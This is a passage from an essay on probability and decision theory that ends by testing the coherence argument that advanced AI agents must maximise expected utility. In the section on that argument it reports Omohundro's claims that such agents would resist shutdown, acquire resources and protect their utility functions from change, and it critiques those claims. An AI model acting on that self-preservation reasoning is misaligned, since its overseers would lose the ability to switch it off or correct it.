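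An agent's probabilities are conglomerable if it can't be certain, before learning which of several mutually exclusive facts is true, that its probability for some event will rise. This agent violates that condition. The owner of a St. Petersburg ticket violated the analogous condition for expected values, but here every payoff before fees lies between 0 and 60.

The agent trades back only because it updates its beliefs by conditionalisation, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Colin Howson, who defends finite additivity in *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), concludes that we must give up conditionalisation as a general rule. Giving it up blocks the argument for trading back, but is a serious drawback for anyone who regards the rule as central to Bayesian reasoning.

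Stinchcombe prefers to add states to the problem. The new states carry the probability that the ordinary ones leave out, and the enlarged prior is countably additive. In the coin example, the agent then has a 1/4 chance of seeing none of the ordinary numbers. This can happen only after heads, and in that case the agent wouldn't trade back. Acts A and B both pay nothing in the new states, so A is better only with probability zero. A single extra state "at infinity" would not be enough, because the prior must still give even and odd numbers a probability of 1/2 each.

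This repair keeps the expected utilities of the original acts, at least when utility is continuous and the consequences are suitably limited. But some sets of new states have no probability, and the agent has to accept that some states the original problem excluded are possible. Gabriel would have to be almost certain that God will pick a planet that isn't on Satan's list, even though the list includes every planet.

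### Whether to require countable additivity

Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the view that probabilities are personal degrees of belief, rejected countable additivity from 1930 onwards. According to Bingham's *Finite Additivity Versus Countable Additivity* (2010), he held that every set should have a probability and that an agent's probabilities only have to be consistent with one another. Howson's *Beyond finite additivity* (2024) adds that he objected to countable additivity because it forbids a uniform distribution over an infinite lottery. The objection has some force, because under countable additivity some finite list of tickets must have at least a 99% chance of containing the winner, even if the agent knows nothing that favours those tickets. In response to infinite books, de Finetti thought that a rational agent need not accept more than finitely many bets at a time.

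Savage thought it "a little better" not to make countable additivity a postulate, mainly because no countably additive probability on all sets of real numbers between 0 and 1 agrees with length, while a finitely additive one does. Bingham notes that finite additivity also has limits. In one or two dimensions, a finitely additive measure can assign every bounded set a size that doesn't change when the set is moved, but Felix Hausdorff showed that this is impossible in three or more.

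Liu finds these reasons inconclusive. Savage himself called it "flagrantly ad hoc" to assume that the states can be divided into any number of equally likely events, so the argument from uniform lotteries fits badly with his theory. Savage's claim about length relies on the continuum hypothesis. Robert Solovay showed that, with a weaker axiom of choice, length can be countably additive on all sets of real numbers if a certain assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. Liu also thinks it is a double standard to assume that agents know every logical consequence of their beliefs but object that infinitely many bets are unrealistic.

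Liu recommends giving probabilities only to a suitable class of sets, which he considers a small loss. Nobody can concretely describe the sets this leaves out, and Savage accepted that his results would still hold without them. Stinchcombe points out that under this restriction, changing an allowed act in a single state always gives another allowed act.

Restricting the events allows countable additivity but does not guarantee it, so a further postulate is needed. Villegas (1964) supplied one called monotone continuity. It applies to a sequence of events in which each contains the one before. If none of them is more likely than some event B, their union must not be more likely than B either. The uniform prior breaks this rule, because the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on are each no more likely than an impossible event, but their union is certain. Liu restates the condition as an eighth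 postulate about preferences. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) offer a more general theorem that allows probabilities that are only finitely additive, and gives countable additivity under an extra condition.

An agent that satisfies this postulate always prefers an act that is at least as good as the alternative in every state and better with positive probability, and it avoids Satan's bets and the two trades with the coin. But Arntzenius and colleagues show that someone can still exploit a countably additive agent with a similar pair of trades if the agent can learn one of uncountably many facts.

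In their example, Gretel throws a dart at random at a square board, and we can take the strip to be the left third. Someone pairs each vertical line in the strip with a different point outside it, so that every point on the board belongs to exactly one pair. After the throw, Gretel learns which pair contains the dart. Whichever pair it is, she becomes confident that the dart is in the strip, because the line contains infinitely many points and is paired with only one. Before she learns the pair, she accepts a bet that costs $3 if the dart is in the strip and pays $2 otherwise. Afterwards she accepts a bet that pays $2 if the dart is in the strip and costs $3 otherwise, so she loses $1 wherever it landed. Each pair had probability zero beforehand. Gretel could avoid the loss by having no probabilities conditional on such events, but she would then need another way to decide what to believe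 when one of them occurs.

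## What the cases mean for coherence arguments about agents

Eve, Gabriel and Gretel all choose by expected utility, yet a trader can take money from each of them. This is awkward for a well-known argument about advanced artificial agents, which treats vulnerability to such losses as a fault of agents that do not maximise expected utility.

### The argument and its premises

Thornley's essay sets out the argument in two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

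1. An agent whose choices do not fit expected-utility maximisation is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of sufficiently advanced artificial agents will fit expected-utility maximisation.

The agent need not calculate probabilities or utilities for its choices to fit the theory.

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, defends the first premise by describing "vulnerabilities", which use up an agent's resources for no benefit. For example, someone with circular preferences between three cities will waste time and fuel driving round them, and a Dutch book costs an agent money. Omohundro's theorem is that an agent with no vulnerabilities must maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Savage started from axioms, which an agent might not satisfy. Omohundro thinks it is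 a stronger argument to show that violating the axioms wastes resources.

To support the second premise, Omohundro compares evolution with self-improvement. A bird attacked its own reflection in his car bumper for hours every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this fault because the bird's ancestors never met shiny bumpers. He argues that a self-improving system would consider all possible situations in advance and remove any vulnerability it found.

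The conclusion matters because Omohundro uses it to predict that maximisers, whatever their goals, will tend to use resources efficiently, protect themselves, acquire more resources and look for new ways to raise their utility. He argues that even a chess program would try to prevent people from switching it off, since it can't win games afterwards. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, describes the argument as a surprisingly simple way to predict behaviour that is otherwise hard to foresee.

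Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes Alice, who has eight apples and an orange. She trades the apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with five apples and an orange, so she would have done better not to trade. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but suggests that people may be unable to spot a powerful machine's lapses, so it will look coherent to them. For choices under uncertainty, he says that "the real argument" is Wald's complete class theorem.

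The examples of driving in circles and losing to a Dutch book show what would happen if someone offered the agent certain trades or bets, whereas the theorem compares whole strategies in the problem the agent actually faces. Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) gives this as a reason to prefer the theorem, arguing that hypothetical betting games give an agent no practical reason to change its decisions.

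### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's own objection, which doesn't depend on infinity, is that none of the theorems people cite states the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent maximises expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms, but doesn't concern dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments restrict an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but Thornley reads it as assuming complete and transitive preferences.

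Preferences are incomplete if the agent can't rank some options. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. They might then trade the egg and the dollar for the album, and the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. Thornley points out that they can avoid this loss without acting against their preferences, by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down.

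One commenter thought the omission was harmless, because plain-English statements of theorems always leave out some assumptions, and the theorem does apply to agents with complete and transitive preferences. Thornley replied that the argument was supposed to establish completeness and transitivity. *Complete Class* sketches how to weaken the theorem's assumptions so that the agent starts with only a ranking in each state rather than numerical losses, but this still assumes the agent has such a ranking. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) also objects that the theorem begins by assuming a utility function.

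### Complete preferences in infinite problems

Even if preferences are complete, the proof in *Complete Class* covers only finite problems, and Demski remarks that the justification for Bayesianism is weaker with unbounded sets. The first premise fails in the earlier cases. Reporting a measurement unchanged is undominated but optimal under no prior. The same is true of passing in Valdes's number game, if the player can't randomise or has only ranked the outcomes.

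A defender can reply that the premise is only that non-maximisers are "liable" to follow dominated strategies, so an agent that avoids them in one problem may still follow one in another. But if we consider all problems, maximisers can also follow dominated strategies, as Eve does when she takes every slice and an agent with linear utility does when it takes all of McGee's bets.

If an agent might be in any computable environment, no policy is dominated, so an agent that always goes left satisfies the second premise. Its behaviour is also consistent with maximising expected utility under some prior, yet it need not protect itself or acquire anything. Omohundro's predictions therefore require further assumptions about the agent's prior and goals.

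### Gustafsson's reply on infinite series of offers

If expected-utility maximisers can also suffer sure losses, it seems that being vulnerable to them can't count against their rivals. The money-pump argument would then prove too much, because it would count against the preferences it was meant to support. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend the axioms of expected utility theory and answers this objection for infinite series of offers.

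Gustafsson requires the agent to know all the offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more doesn't necessarily show irrationality. Such an agent can use backward induction, predicting its later choices and taking them into account now. This defeats the usual money pump, because an agent with circular preferences can foresee the loss and stop trading early.

Gustafsson therefore uses a different series of offers. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and currently has A. It can pay a small fee to keep A and end the offers. If it refuses, it is offered B in exchange for A, and if it refuses that, it is offered C in exchange for A. It would accept C at the last step, so at the second step it would choose between B and C, and take B. Its first choice is then between B and A minus the fee. Because it prefers A to B by more than the fee, it pays, although it could have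 kept A for free by refusing every offer.

In the infinite version, every offer gives the agent more money, and turning one down ends the series. If the agent accepts them all, it must return its gains and pay a penalty. Suppose each offer adds $1 and the penalty is also $1. Turning down the first offer is then worth 0, the second 1, and the third 2, while accepting them all is worth −1.

Gustafsson argues that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, the agent would predict at the first offer that accepting would lead it to accept all the others and lose $1. Refusing would leave it with $0, so it should refuse, which contradicts the assumption.

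To show that rationality doesn't even permit accepting every offer, he adds a stronger rule, "preventative backward induction", under which an option is irrational if one of its rationally permitted results is worse than every permitted result of the alternative. If accepting every offer were permitted, accepting the first could lead to −1, which is worse than the 0 from refusing. Accepting the first offer would then be irrational, so accepting every offer isn't permitted.

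This doesn't mean the agent should always stop at once. Gustafsson describes a variant that begins with a chance to leave by paying a smaller penalty, so stopping at once would mean paying for something the agent could have kept for free. For such cases he sketches a rule that an agent should act only on a reason it would still find compelling at the later choices that reason leads to. Not wanting to pay for what one already has is such a reason, so the agent can leave with its original money. A plan to stop after, say, a million offers fails the test because the agent will see nothing special about that number when it gets there.

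### How far the reply succeeds

The same backward reasoning rules out stopping at any particular offer. Suppose rationality requires the agent to refuse the fifth offer and keep $4. By Gustafsson's argument, if it accepted the fifth offer, it would refuse a later one and end with at least $5. It should therefore accept the fifth offer. As with the growing prize, every plan is ruled out, so refuting the plan of accepting everything doesn't show what a maximiser would do instead.

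The rule Gustafsson sketches fills this gap, but only by giving the agent's original holdings a special role. In the case of Satan's apple, Bales objected to giving the status quo such importance. The rule also requires the agent to refuse a dollar that it could take and keep.

Gustafsson also considers an agent that uses a randomising device to turn down each offer with a small probability. If that probability is 1/1,000, the agent accepts 999 offers on average and is certain to stop eventually. But when the result is to stop, the agent may be tempted to run the device again.

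The reply also depends on the rule that refusing an offer ends the series, which Satan's apple lacks. If Eve expects to take all the later slices, taking the first gives her −9 and refusing it gives her −9.5. She should therefore take it, so Gustafsson's contradiction doesn't arise. His preventative rule also permits taking it. Although Eve knows the whole series in advance, she ends up far worse off than if she had taken no slices.

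In a note, Gustafsson contrasts his view with that of Arntzenius and colleagues, who hold that an agent must accept every offer if it can neither bind itself nor influence its later choices. He says his argument assumes neither ability. But in his series, refusing an offer does influence what happens later, because it ends the offers.

A defender could say that nothing forces the maximiser into this loss, because backward reasoning also allows one of Eve's plans for stopping after ten slices. Someone with circular preferences cannot escape Gustafsson's finite pump this way. That difference is real, but the same defence is available to agents with incomplete preferences, since nothing forces the owner of the egg to make both trades.

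Some of the earlier losses don't involve an infinite series of offers. The owner of a St. Petersburg ticket pays $50 to avoid learning its value, even though they could have kept the ticket for free. They use foresight, know the whole arrangement and face only two decisions.

Gustafsson's defence of expected utility theory doesn't cover this case, because it is limited to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. He notes that extending the theory to countably many outcomes requires a further principle, that if every part of one mixture is at least as good as the corresponding part of another, then the first mixture is at least as good as the second. Russell and Isaacs showed that a closely related principle requires bounded utilities, so only someone who gives up unbounded utility can extend the theory this way.

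Gustafsson also concedes that in his infinite series the agent can't avoid forgoing a sure benefit, because stopping later would always have been better. He therefore treats only exploitability as a sign of irrationality. The argument about artificial agents uses the broader notion of a dominated strategy. Every strategy in his series is dominated, so no agent, however advanced, can avoid dominated strategies as the second premise requires. Restating the argument in terms of exploitation would avoid this problem, but the argument would then not apply to agents that merely pass up sure gains.

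### Agents that face finitely many choices

Another reply is that no real agent faces infinitely many choices, whereas circular preferences can cost an agent money within three trades. The finite theorem supports the first premise if we restrict that premise to finite problems and assume complete preferences. Some of the remaining gaps are small in practice, such as the one for the agent that reports its measurements unchanged.

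An agent can be certain that its choices will end but not know any upper limit on their number. It then has no last step from which to start backward induction. Whether this matters depends on its utilities and its prior.

Let S(t) be the agent's probability that it will still be able to choose at step t. In the growing-prize problem, if the agent gets nothing once its choices end, a plan to stop at step t is worth

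S(t) × (1 − 1/(t + 1)).

If there is a 10% chance of the game ending before each new step, S(t) is 0.9ᵗ. This is the earlier discounted problem, in which stopping at step 3 is best. More generally, S(t) shrinks to zero if the prior is countably additive and the agent is certain that its choices will end. If its utilities also all lie between −M and M, its choices from step t onwards change its expected utility by at most 2M × S(t). It can therefore treat a sufficiently distant step as the last and reason backwards from there with little error.

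This repair fails in three cases:

- **Unbounded utility.** In Blackwell's example, where each wait either roughly doubles the prize or loses it, waiting one more step always adds 1/2 to the expected value. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore always waits. It almost surely loses everything after finitely many choices.
- **A prior that is only finitely additive.** If the agent considers every possible last step equally likely, S(t) is 1 for every t. It is certain that the end will come, but never has a reason to take the growing prize now instead of later.
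- **Some chance that the choices never end.** Suppose Eve gives a probability of 1% to an endless series of slices and otherwise expects a very long one. Taking every slice is then worth about 0.9 to her, while stopping after ten is worth 0.999.

The first two problems can arise even though the agent makes only finitely many choices.

This reply is also in tension with Omohundro's defence of the second premise. He expects a self-improving system to consider all possible situations, not just likely ones. If it can ignore infinite series of bets because nobody will offer them, it can also ignore circular trades that nobody will offer. If it does consider every situation, and its utility is linear in money, it will discover that it would accept all of McGee's bets. Bounding its utility would remove this vulnerability, but Omohundro also expects such systems to protect their utility functions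 from change, so it would have to keep its utilities and find some way to commit itself to refusing some of the bets.

### Support from how a theory ranks ways of choosing

Expected utility theory may be defensible without the argument from losses. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) calls a decision theory self-recommending if using it is permissible by its own standards. He argues that many rivals to expected utility theory are not self-recommending, and that this counts against them.

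Pettigrew (2025), in *Choosing from a point of view*, gives a pair of bets that can illustrate the problem. One bookmaker charges £1 for a bet that pays £3 if the tennis player Paolini wins her match, and another charges £1 for a bet that pays £3 if she loses. Each bet gains £2 or loses £1. Consider an agent that always chooses the option with the best worst result. Offered the bets one at a time, it declines both, because breaking even is better than losing £1. But buying both guarantees a gain of £1. If the agent applied its rule to whole policies in advance, it would choose to buy both, so by its own rule it should not decide one bet at a time.

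An expected-utility maximiser avoids this in ordinary problems. Suppose it doesn't know which of several decision problems it will face. The expected utility of a policy is then

EU(policy) = sum over all problems of P(problem) × EU(the policy's choice in that problem).

Improving the choice in one problem doesn't affect the other terms, so the best policy is to maximise expected utility in each problem. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) report that decision theories that accommodate attitudes to risk sometimes give specific advice but also classify that way of choosing as impermissible. They say Savage's version of expected utility theory does not have this flaw.

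Unlike a money pump, this argument needs no trader. But it assumes that each problem has a best choice and that the expected utilities are finite and add up in the usual way, and these assumptions don't hold in all the infinite cases. In two of the problems, an agent that maximises expected utility would reject in advance a policy of doing so at each step. The owner of a St. Petersburg ticket would reject its own later policy of always paying to swap, and Eve would reject a policy of judging every slice separately.

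It can also do so in finite problems where someone predicts the agent's choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) says that we would expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and criticises causal decision theory for advising agents to change how they decide as soon as possible. The calculation above avoids this only by assuming that the agent's policy doesn't affect which problem it faces or what state it is in.

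*Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Hammond, 1988) starts instead from decision trees, diagrams that show an agent's choices, chance events and uncertain states as branching points. Hammond requires behaviour to depend only on the possible consequences, and to be the same in part of a tree as it would be if that part were the whole tree. With a continuity condition, these requirements lead to expected-utility maximisation. Hammond's trees are finite, so his result doesn't cover the problems in which Eve and the agent with the growing prize go wrong.

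None of these arguments shows that an advanced agent will end up maximising expected utility. The agent that declined both tennis bets could fix its mistake by comparing whole policies and choosing the one with the best worst-case result. It would then buy both bets without assigning any probability to Paolini winning. Someone who saw only that purchase could still describe the agent as an expected-utility maximiser that puts her chance of winning between one third and two thirds.
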